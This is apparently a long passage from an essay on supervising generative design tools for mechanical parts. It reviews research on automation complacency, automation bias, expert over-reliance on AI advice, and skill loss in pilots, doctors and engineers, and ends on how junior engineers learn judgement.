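A second agent that worked from the written requirement and the finished geometry, without seeing the first agent's load list, would catch many errors in units and totals. But a requirement such as "12 kN at the three mounting bolts" could mean 12 kN in total or on each bolt, and two copies of the same model are likely to interpret it the same way. Their results would then agree even if that interpretation was wrong, and only someone who knows the machine could tell whether the bracket will hold.

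## Why supervising engineers miss errors

Even an engineer who knows the machine well can approve a bad bracket, because people are poor at watching for faults that rarely appear. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, mostly in jobs like watching radar screens, running process plants and flying aircraft. The evidence from design work is newer and comes mainly from studies of students.

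### Bainbridge on monitoring

Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers automate the process-plant tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest. That usually includes monitoring the automatic system and taking over if it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, but she argued that monitoring is hard even for someone whose skills are intact.

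Supervising engineers miss errors partly because their attention lapses. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system stops working, and operators don't watch closely after a long period without trouble. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An engineer filling in a review form can likewise copy a safety factor of 2 without noticing the value.

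Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the operator's job, which she called an "impossible task." A company automates a decision because a computer makes it better than a person, then asks a person to check the computer. The operator can't follow the calculation as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why anyone should trust it to overrule the computer.

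That description is too strong for design review. An engineer can't follow an optimizer through every round of density updates, but can check the finished part without doing so, and a hand estimate of the stress takes only minutes. The half-hour limit also matters less, since a bracket doesn't change when the engineer's attention lapses. The vague standard of acceptability is still a problem, though. A bracket designed for a third of its real load usually looks reasonable, so an engineer who doesn't know why the software put a strut in a certain place may judge the part by its appearance and miss the error.

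Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault. If a cooling valve slowly clogs, the controller opens it further, and the displayed temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open. Optimizers hide wrong inputs similarly, because they adjust the shape until it meets the stated limits under whatever loads they receive. The two three-hole brackets with wrong loads therefore looked equally safe in their reports.

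### Constant and varying reliability

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how well people watch an automated system. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

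For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between high and low every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine detected roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with roughly four-fifths in the group with the varying routine.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected malfunctions very well and the routine's reliability made no difference. So the participants who missed malfunctions were able to see them, but they were giving their attention to the tasks that were not automated. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey drew the same conclusion from a larger body of research. They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and is not removed by simple practice.

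The 1993 experiment is evidence that people stop checking a system whose performance never seems to change. It doesn't quite show that people check better tools less carefully, as is often claimed, because the constant routine lowered detection whether it was good or poor.

More direct evidence about better tools comes from an experiment with recruiters, reported by Harvard D3, a Harvard research institute. Researchers randomly gave recruiters an AI assistant that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, or no assistant, and told them which kind they had. The recruiters with the 75% assistant did better than those with the 85% one. They spent more time on each application and learned where the assistant went wrong, while those with the better assistants worked faster and delegated more. Engineers who have come to trust a design tool have the same reason to work faster, although checking a bracket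 has little in common with judging job applications.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias takes two forms, errors of omission (missing a problem the system did not flag) and errors of commission (following the system's wrong advice). An engineer who never checks for buckling because the software gave no warning makes an error of omission. The student who accepted a bracket with no room for its bolt made an error of commission.

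Errors of commission should be easier to prevent, since the engineer can often see evidence that contradicts the software. To avoid an error of omission, the engineer has to look for a problem that nothing on the screen suggests. Examples of such problems include missing load cases and the weak tricell walls of the Sleipner A platform, which the design software left off its list of critical locations.

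The flight-simulator experiments measured errors of omission. Most newer experiments with AI advice, including those with engineers and doctors described below, measure errors of commission, because it is much easier to show people a wrong recommendation and count how many accept it. We may therefore learn little from them about how often engineers overlook a missing load.

### A calculation with invented numbers

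A better tool makes fewer errors, but its users may also catch a smaller share of them. This table uses invented numbers to show how these effects combine. The miss rates are close to those in the 1993 experiment, but nobody has measured miss rates for design review.

| | Current tool | Better tool | Better tool, five times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
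| Share of parts with a fault | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Faulty parts | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Share of faults that reviewers miss | 20% | 67% | 67% |
| Faulty parts released | 4 | about 3.4 | about 17 |

For the same number of parts, the better tool is still slightly safer. It produces a quarter as many faults, so reviewers would have to miss four times as large a share of them, or 80%, to cancel out the gain. The manufacturer has to deal with four times as many failures only when it releases five times as many parts. Even then, each part is slightly less likely to be faulty than before.

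Most of this increase comes from the higher miss rate. If reviewers still missed only 20% of faults, the company would release 5 faulty parts out of 5,000, barely more than the original 4. The increase also depends on the extra parts going into use. If engineers generate five times as many candidates but release the same number as before, the middle column applies.

The calculation also treats all faults as equally hard to find, but they probably aren't. A better tool will probably eliminate obvious faults first, such as missing holes, so wrong loads and hidden dimension links will make up more of what remains. Reviewers might then miss a larger share of the remaining faults even if they worked just as carefully, and their company could mistakenly blame complacency.

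### Truss designers with AI advice

The evidence closest to engineering comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who asked people to design trusses, frameworks of straight bars like those in many bridges. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) gave some teams a deep-learning assistant and changed the problem abruptly partway through. The assistant helped weak teams before the change but hurt strong teams throughout.

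Carnegie Mellon University's research summary, *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, attributes the harm to mental overload and misplaced confidence. Overload is plausible because a strong team already has a plan and must also evaluate every suggestion. Bainbridge described a similar result from 1980, in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

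Other experiments on engineering design have been more favorable to AI. *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022) reports that drone-design teams with AI help did better than teams without it, and that the help made them more agile when the problem changed, gradually or abruptly. In *Adaptation Through Communication*, teams of people and AI partners performed about as well as all-human teams after an unexpected change in the design constraints. So the truss result probably depends on how good the advice is, and does not show that AI advice generally harms good design teams. All of these experiments tested advice given during design, whereas a supervising engineer often sees only the finished part.

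*Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) analyzed individual decisions in an online experiment in which 100 mechanical engineering students improved a series of trusses, one step at a time. The students chose a step, saw the AI's suggestion, and either accepted it or did something else. They gained 5 points for a step that helped and lost 5 for one that did not. During the first 20 problems, the AI was right 80% of the time for half the students and 20% of the time for the rest.

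The task was difficult. The students' own first choices were right about a third of the time and would have earned an average of about −35 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Accepting every suggestion would have earned about +60 points with the good AI and −60 with the poor one, so the students had good reason to follow the good AI and ignore the poor one, if they could tell which they had.

Students who had less confidence in their own ability relied more on the poor AI. Their actual ability was almost unrelated to how much they relied on it (the correlation was −0.04). Losing points could explain part of the link between low confidence and reliance, but the link was already present in the ratings students gave before the first problem. With the good AI, confidence and reliance were not significantly related.

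Capable engineers who doubt themselves may accept a bad result from the software, and engineers with more confidence than skill may reject a good one. This is a problem for any company that expects its best engineers to catch the software's errors.

### Blaming oneself for bad advice

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, describe how overreliance on AI might get worse over time. When the AI performed badly, people often blamed themselves and lost confidence in their own judgment. Because their self-confidence determined whether they accepted a suggestion, they kept relying on the poor AI, in what the paper calls a vicious cycle.

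But these participants were playing chess. The accompanying data, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), come from 100 people who each solved 30 puzzles with AI suggestions. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports different results from the truss task. The students' self-confidence was at first about the same with a good AI as with a poor one, so bad advice did not immediately start the cycle. Poor performance instead lowered their confidence in the AI, which is the sensible reaction.

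When the AI's accuracy changed without notice after 20 problems, the truss students mistakenly lost confidence in themselves, even if the AI had improved. Software vendors also change their tools, sometimes without explaining how the results will differ. An engineer who gets unfamiliar shapes after an update may wonder whether he entered something wrong. He may be right, so it is hard to tell whether he or the update caused the difference.

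### How often experts give in to wrong advice

Experienced professionals also follow wrong advice, though perhaps less often than the participants in many laboratory studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then two weeks later judged the same images with estimates from a real AI model. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

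The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But in about 7% of the AI-assisted assessments (about 39 of 560, if everyone completed all 20 images), an expert who had been right switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells for a common DNA test.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the experts must have given in to the AI in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong. But some of them might have changed their answers anyway, because such estimates vary a good deal from one occasion to the next. Rosbach and colleagues report that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

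Few of the experts seem to have obeyed the AI blindly, but on average its estimate influenced their final answer nearly as much as their own earlier estimate did. That is enough to cause errors. If an expert's own estimate is 30% and the AI's is 16%, the midpoint is 23%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold.

Averaging the two results would be even less appropriate for a bracket. If an engineer calculates a stress of 360 megapascals by hand and the software reports 120, the average of 240 is not a better estimate. One of the two calculations probably uses the wrong load, and the engineer has to find out which.

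Time limits did not make the experts change right answers to wrong ones more often, but the resulting errors were larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less. That is encouraging for companies with experienced reviewers, but an engineer who has reviewed a dozen generated parts may be less prepared than a pathologist who has made thousands of these estimates.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that experts often struggle to recognize an AI's mistakes and recover from them. Its writers test teams of people and AI in health care and other fields, and in their experiments AI made people perform either slightly better or much worse. They developed the testing method they describe, which is a reason for caution, but the asymmetry is plausible where people already do the job well, because AI then has little room to improve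 their performance.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), who reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. They reported that nine studies had found automation bias and four had not. All four that found none used domain experts on tasks from their own work. Three other studies with experts and realistic tasks did find bias, but it was much weaker than elsewhere.

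Many of the studies that found strong bias tested crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no relevant knowledge and earned more by finishing quickly, so Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many of them had no reason to check. Engineers approving their own company's parts may not behave the same way, and the 67% miss rate in the invented example may well be too high.

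The tally is rough, however. The list of nine studies includes one twice, and the subgroups add up to ten. The studies also differed in much more than their participants, including task difficulty. Most asked people to accept or reject a recommendation, so they are better evidence about errors of commission than about errors of omission, such as a load case that nobody entered.

Motivation may also matter less when an error takes a lot of work to correct. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favorable view of AI. An engineer who rejects a generated bracket may have to set up the problem again and wait for new results, but can approve it with a signature.

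### Too little trust

Engineers can also make the opposite mistake and reject output better than their own. A student in the truss study who ignored every suggestion from the good AI would have been correct about a third of the time instead of 80%. The participants in the drone experiment who switched to the lower-scoring design after seeing the pictures may have made the same mistake.

People tend to give advice less weight than it deserves. Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that people typically move only about 30% of the way from their own estimate toward someone else's, although moving halfway would generally be reasonable if the advice is independent and given in good faith. *The Confidence Equation*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, describes the same tendency in prediction experiments. Participants stayed close to their first estimates, and those who moved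 further toward the AI's made smaller errors. When additional data contradicted the AI, participants fell back on intuition. Moving toward the AI's estimate would help less if the AI were often wrong, so the result doesn't justify following every tool.

False alarms are a common cause of distrust. Suppose a checking program reviews 1,000 parts, 5 of which are faulty. It flags 4 of the faulty parts, but also 5% of the sound ones, or about 50. Only about 7% of its warnings are then correct. An engineer who investigates the first twenty and finds one real fault will be tempted to dismiss the rest, most of which will indeed be false. This problem gets worse as the design tool improves, because there are fewer real faults among the same number of false alarms.

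Trusting an AI-generated design too little is usually less dangerous than trusting it too much, but it still has drawbacks. An engineer who thickens every slender strut may cancel out the weight saving that justified using the software. On an aircraft part, the extra mass increases fuel use for decades. Thickening can also cause harm if it makes one section so stiff that it draws load from neighboring sections.

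### Review under deadlines, with little feedback

Engineers reviewing a design should have an advantage over the participants in most of these experiments. Unlike someone who has to catch a malfunction on a flight simulator within seconds, an engineer can stop, repeat a calculation, ask a colleague or come back the next morning.

Engineers who have time for a review may not spend it on the review, though. The people who only had to monitor the simulator did very well, but few engineers have only one task. Engineers review a part between meetings and other projects, often close to a release date, and the software appears to have done the work already. This resembles the condition in which people missed most of the malfunctions. The pathology experiment also suggests that hurrying makes the errors larger.

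Reviewers of generated parts usually see the software's answer before they have one of their own. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on an AI if they see its recommendation before they form an opinion. In traditional design, engineers develop an idea of where the forces go while drawing the part. A reviewer who opens a finished bracket with a stress plot that shows no problems may never form their own expectation to compare with the plot.

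Perhaps the largest difference is that participants in the experiments got better feedback than practicing engineers do. The truss students found out after every step whether they had been right, and some still misjudged themselves and the AI. Engineers may wait months for a prototype test to reveal a mistake, or years for a fatigue crack to appear. By then the software has probably changed, and the person who approved the part may work somewhere else.

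Faults also become too rare to learn from. If an engineer reviews 100 parts a year and each has a 2% chance of being faulty, there is only about a 13% chance that the year will pass without a fault. If each has a 0.5% chance, that rises to about 61%. After a year without faults, a careful reviewer would have the same record as one who approved everything without looking.

Some errors produce no feedback. A bracket designed for three times its real load does not break, so unless someone questions its weight, the engineer has no reason to change how they enter the next load.

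## Skill loss in experienced engineers

Engineers who get no feedback on their past reviews may not notice their own skills fading. Lack of practice alone is enough to erode a skill, and generative tools take over some of the work that experienced engineers have practiced for decades. The best evidence on how this affects skill comes from airline pilots and from doctors who perform colonoscopies. The pilots could still fly by hand but often lost track of where they were, while studies of the doctors have had conflicting results.

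### What CAD skill consists of

"CAD skill" covers at least five abilities, and generative tools affect them differently.

The first skill is operating the software, which includes ordering the modeling steps so that later changes don't break the model. Generative tools remove much of this practice. A supervisor still needs some of this skill to thicken a strut or find out which dimension controls a bolt circle, but anyone can look up a forgotten command in a minute.

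Spatial reasoning is harder to look up. An engineer who models a housing has to picture how a screw will reach its hole before adding the wall in front of the hole. A reviewer sees the finished wall and has less to imagine, but still has to notice if it leaves no room for a screwdriver.

Engineers practice estimating stress and stiffness whenever they change a shape and guess the effect. Suppose an engineer thickens a plate from 5 to 6 millimeters, which should make it about 73% stiffer in bending (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). If FEA then shows that the whole part deflects only 10% less, the engineer learns from the wrong guess that the plate accounted for only about a quarter of the movement and that the rest comes from somewhere else, perhaps a bolted joint. When an optimizer sets the thickness, the engineer doesn't have to guess and so misses this practice.

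Engineers learn about manufacturing largely from complaints about their designs. A machinist sends back a design with a pocket that no cutter can reach, and the engineer remembers it. Generative tools apply many manufacturing rules automatically, so these complaints become rarer. But the supervising engineer still has to choose the manufacturing settings, and in the ship-engine study, one engineer with 30 years of experience accepted the defaults.

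The last ability, spotting a bad design, draws on the other four and on a memory of past failures. Generative tools may give engineers more practice at this, since an engineer can review 80 candidates in an afternoon. But reviewing them teaches little if the engineer never learns which would have failed.

| Ability | Does generation remove the practice? | Does a supervisor need it? |
|---|---|---|
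| Operating the software | Mostly | A little, for edits and for reading the model |
| Spatial reasoning | Partly | Yes, for fit and assembly |
| Estimating stress and stiffness | Mostly, unless the engineer still checks by hand | Yes, to catch wrong loads |
| Knowing how parts are made | Partly | Yes, from the set-up onward |
| Spotting a bad design | No, but feedback may be missing | Yes, this is most of the job |

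These answers are inferred from what the tasks involve, not from measurements of engineers. They suggest that operating the software is the skill that generative tools replace most completely and that supervisors need least. Estimating is the main worry, because the tools remove most of the practice and supervisors still depend on the skill.

### Bainbridge on lost practice

Besides the difficulty of monitoring automatic systems, Bainbridge described how companies keep operators for the cases the automation can't handle, while the automation takes away the practice that would prepare them for those cases.

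"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an operator moving a plant from one output level to another. An experienced operator does this smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. The fine judgment of how much to adjust, and when, fades first. An experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for a while may therefore perform like a beginner. If the plant responds oddly, he can't easily tell whether it has a fault or he has misjudged the adjustment. He usually has to take over because something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running.

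In design, the equivalent is a generated bracket that fails its crash simulation three weeks before release. The optimizer can't model the crash, so someone has to reshape the part by hand. An engineer who hasn't done that for five years may add a rib, see the stress rise somewhere else, and not know whether the rib was a bad idea or the mesh was too coarse.

Bainbridge made a similar argument about knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. She reported a concern that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If the same is true of design, good results from today's supervising engineers don't show that the arrangement will last. (How beginners are to acquire the skill at all is a separate problem.)

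Her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies. Engineers usually have time to refresh a faded skill from a textbook or an old part, so skill loss that would make an operator lose the plant may only delay an engineer by a week. But refreshing a skill this way helps only engineers who realize they are out of practice.

### Airline pilots flying without the computer

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which abilities pilots keep. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours, flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings in a full simulator at a NASA research center. The researchers switched off the automation in stages. At the lowest level of automation, the pilots steered by hand using only the basic instruments.

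Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced flying that way, but the group still did it fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 15% of cases, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their worst result came at a middle level of automation, when they steered by hand while following the computer's instructions. During aborted landings, they missed 38% of the assigned speeds with those instructions but only 6% without them.

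The pilots did much worse on the thinking tasks. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft along its route, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All of them had trained on beacons early in their careers, but none still practiced. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to operate the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abort the landing if the runway isn't in sight, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted altitude. Some read an altitude from the chart and said it aloud but never descended to it. Only one pilot finished without a significant error.

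Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without the computer has to keep a picture of the flight in mind: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it." An engineer who shapes a part by hand builds a similar picture of where the forces go. The optimizer and its stress plot provide that picture for the engineer, much as the map display does for a pilot.

The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the failure warnings. Nearly every pilot said that something was wrong, but far fewer worked out what. When the heading indicator drifted, 15 pilots mentioned a problem, 10 compared the indicator with the other instruments and 9 diagnosed the fault. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practiced with puzzling instrument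 readings did no better. Several participants in the ship-engine bracket study similarly doubted a result but could not trace the cause.

The study by Casner and colleagues is the best evidence that supervisors keep manual skills better than mental ones. Its findings match those of a 1971 experiment that they cite, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. But nobody had tested the 16 pilots in the study earlier in their careers, so it can't show how much skill each had lost. The copilot in the simulator was also told not to point out mistakes, whereas a real copilot would point them out.

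Casner and colleagues think that pilots can keep their thinking skills by closely following what the computer does. Every couple of minutes, they asked pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight computer on, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), which fits the explanation, but people who daydream easily might make more errors even if they had lost no skill. The study makes it plausible, but does not show, that engineers can get enough practice by following an optimizer's result closely and asking why each strut is there.

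### Doctors searching without AI

The most widely discussed study of AI and skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel through a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that installed such a system in late 2021. The centers switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

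The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

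But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The drop was largest in the centers that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

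It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any ability. Three months is a short time to lose a skill practiced for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on. Such a change would be closer to complacency than to skill decay. The distinction matters for a manufacturer because an inattentive engineer may do better when a review is important, but that importance won't help an engineer who can no longer estimate a stress.

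In the Polish data, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was about 3 points above their unassisted rate in the same months, but 3 points below their rate before the AI was introduced (a difference that could be due to chance). Comparing only assisted and unassisted work from the same months could therefore overstate the AI's benefit. The same could happen when comparing engineers' work with and without a design tool they have got used to.

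### Later studies and replies

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed.

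The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would again point to attention more than ability. The results may also differ because the Norwegian trial didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, so it would have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones.

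The trial also does not rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors, converted back to a detection rate, extends down to about 23%, so a true decline of 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish result, would still fit the data.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations in rooms with and without AI at one center in Japan from 2021 to 2023. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may get better with experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

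*Augmentation or erosion?*, an autumn 2026 review on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from the same autumn, calls the colonoscopy results inconsistent. Lasting skill loss from AI in experienced doctors is therefore possible but unproven.

Some doctors also dispute that a loss would be bad. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in their published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest that a doctor with reliable AI may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about a growth. They compare this shift with calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve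 the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues answered that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

The case for reallocation is strongest where the tool clearly helps and is always available. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals, in which detection rose with AI for doctors at every skill level. A hospital might accept some loss of unaided skill in return. A manufacturer has less reason to, because it relies on engineers' unaided judgment every day to catch the design tool's mistakes, not just when the software is down.

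### From the drawing board to CAD

Engineers went through a comparable change when CAD software replaced the drawing board. On a drawing board, they found the true length of a sloping pipe by constructing an extra view of it at the right angle. CAD software gives the length at a click, and few engineers today could construct the view.

Mike Cooley, an Irish design engineer and trade unionist who worked in Britain, warned about this kind of loss in *Architect or Bee?*, first published in 1980. The title comes from a passage in Marx, which Hill quotes in a Counterfire review of the 2015 edition. Marx writes that a bee builds better cells than many architects, but even the worst architect imagines the structure before building it. Cooley feared that computers would take over the imagining and leave designers to serve the machine. He thought that much of designers' knowledge was tacit, learned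 by doing and impossible to write down fully, so it would disappear when they stopped doing the work. He still argued, as Hill describes it, that people could organize technology for social good instead of profit.

Robertson and Radcliffe (2009), in *Impact of CAD tools on creative problem solving in engineering design*, observed a small team of working engineers designing a new kind of product, then surveyed CAD users about four ways the software might influence problem solving. One was favorable, since CAD makes ideas easier to see and explain to others. The others were circumscribed thinking, in which designers consider only what the software makes easy; premature fixation, in which they resist changing a model they have worked hard on; and bounded ideation, in which long hours at the computer leave them with fewer ideas. An account of the group's international survey, which covered 255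 CAD users in 32 countries, reports support for all but bounded ideation.

The engineers reported both gains and losses, but they were describing their own habits, and the survey didn't test whether anyone had become a worse designer. Generative tools may even reduce premature fixation, because an engineer has less reason to defend a model that was generated quickly than one that took two days to build.

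The evidence from architecture is similarly mixed. O'Connell and Spencer (1991), in *The Coming of CAD and the Changing Culture of the Architect's Practice*, found that some firms used CAD to draft more efficiently, others to communicate with clients or impress them, and some to involve a building's future occupants in the design. Lawson (2002), in *CAD and Creativity*, examined the claim that CAD liberates architects' imagination and found the software "somewhat wanting."

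The loss of drafting skill is a poor guide to what generative tools will do, because drafters who moved to CAD still chose the shape themselves. This evidence doesn't show that engineers became worse at judging designs when they gave up the drawing board, or that they will still judge designs well if they give up modeling.

### Designers' reports about themselves

Some designers of apps, websites and other digital products already say that AI is weakening their skills. This evidence is self-reported, and none of it comes from mechanical engineers.

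*De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 120 articles by user-experience designers, 62 Reddit posts and 1,575 comments. The writers were mostly hopeful that AI would take over repetitive work and leave more time for strategy and creative decisions, but they also worried about relying on it too much and losing essential skills. One commenter complained that AI doesn't save time if its output has to be verified. The study collected opinions and did not test skills, and people who post about AI probably have stronger opinions than those who don't.

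In a 2026 workshop paper, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Tools on Design Thinking and Skills*, Honey Mehta, a designer at a camera company, describes designers who had trouble explaining what was wrong with an AI-generated layout, although they would have seen the same fault at once in their own work. Mehta also reports that designers felt confident and satisfied with AI but found it harder to work without it. The paper is one practitioner's reflection and contains no data. If Mehta is right that designers' confidence doesn't reliably reflect their competence, then their statements about their own skills, including those in this paper, are weak evidence of either skill loss or its absence.

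### Does it matter who builds the shape?

Many engineers see geometry as a means to an end. In their view, a company needs a bracket that holds, and an engineer's ability to draw one benefits nobody, like skill with a slide rule today. The pilot study partly supports this view, since the manual skill held up with little practice and engineers could probably refresh it if necessary. They can practice the thinking skills in other ways, such as using a pencil and a free-body diagram to work out where the forces go in a generated bracket, and the hours saved on modeling leave more time for this. Modeling also includes much work that teaches nothing, such as repeatedly repairing a fillet that fails.

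Engineers could safely lose the skill of using a slide rule, but the habit of estimating that came with it was worth keeping. A slide rule gives the digits of an answer but not the decimal point, so the same setting can mean 3.6, 36 or 360 megapascals, and engineers had to estimate the size of the answer themselves every time. Calculators removed the need for these estimates, which had been useful practice for catching errors like the factor of three in the bolt-hole example.

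The other side makes the same argument about modeling. Building a shape takes hundreds of small decisions, and conflicts appear along the way. An engineer who places a bolt has to leave room for its head and for the wrench, and may then find that the wrench hits a hose that no requirement mentioned. The engineer learns from a colleague that the hose moves when the engine is hot, and adds a limit that wasn't in the specification. A generative tool needs that limit before it starts. If engineers discover such limits mainly by building, a supervisor who never builds will list fewer constraints and have less idea of what is missing. Saadi and Yang's interviewee who discovered missing forces only after seeing a first result shows that people do find constraints by working on a shape. But that interviewee was using a generative tool, so reacting to generated shapes may also reveal some of the missing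 constraints.

Both sides lack the evidence they need. There seems to be no long-term study of engineers who use generative design, although a thorough search might find one. Saadi and Yang interviewed users, and people took part in the bracket and drone experiments for a few hours at most. Mehta was still calling for long-term studies of designers in 2026.

A company could test the two views by randomly assigning experienced engineers to generate their parts or model them by hand for a year. Both groups would review finished parts with planted faults before and after that year. Calculation would reveal some of the faults, such as a wrong total load. Others would be problems builders tend to run into, such as a bolt no wrench can reach or a limit missing from the specification. If geometry is only a means to an end, both groups should find as many faults of each kind as before. If engineers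 discover constraints by building, the generative group should find fewer of the second kind than the manual group. If it finds fewer of only the first kind, engineers may need more hand calculation, not more modeling. A retest after a month of manual work would help show whether any loss was a lapse of attention, as the colonoscopy studies tentatively suggest.

To detect a drop from 80% to 70% in the share of faults found, such a study would need roughly 290 judgments per group. If each engineer reviewed 20 faulty parts, that would take about 15 engineers per group, or somewhat more in practice because one engineer's judgments tend to be similar.

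## How new engineers learn judgement

Experienced engineers learned to judge parts largely by designing them, and graduates who start with generative tools may never get that practice. In two randomized experiments, one with programmers and one with school students, people who could get finished answers from AI learned less. Studies of engineering students are smaller and less conclusive, and in one, students who used AI became better at finding errors.

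### Building, correction and failure

Suppose a junior engineer designs an aluminum housing that has a pocket 40 millimeters deep with sharp inner corners. The CAD program accepts this, but a milling cutter is round and can't cut an inner corner with a radius smaller than its own. Her supervisor circles the corners on the drawing and asks for a radius of 3 millimeters, which a cutter 6 millimeters in diameter can make.

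Then the machinist calls to say that a 6-millimeter cutter bends and vibrates when it reaches 40 millimeters into a pocket, which leaves the walls rough. Bending stiffness grows with the fourth power of the diameter, so a 10-millimeter cutter of the same length is (10/6)⁴, or almost eight times, as stiff. The machinist could use one if the corners had a radius of 5 millimeters instead of 3. The junior engineer learns that a small change to the radius of a corner nobody looks at can greatly affect how hard a part is to make.

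Supervisors also use mark-ups to ask for reasons. If a junior engineer puts a tolerance of 0.01 millimeters on every hole, the supervisor may ask what each hole is for, and the engineer may find that only one locates a bearing. Later, a prototype that cracks at a notch shows the engineer where the stress was higher than expected.

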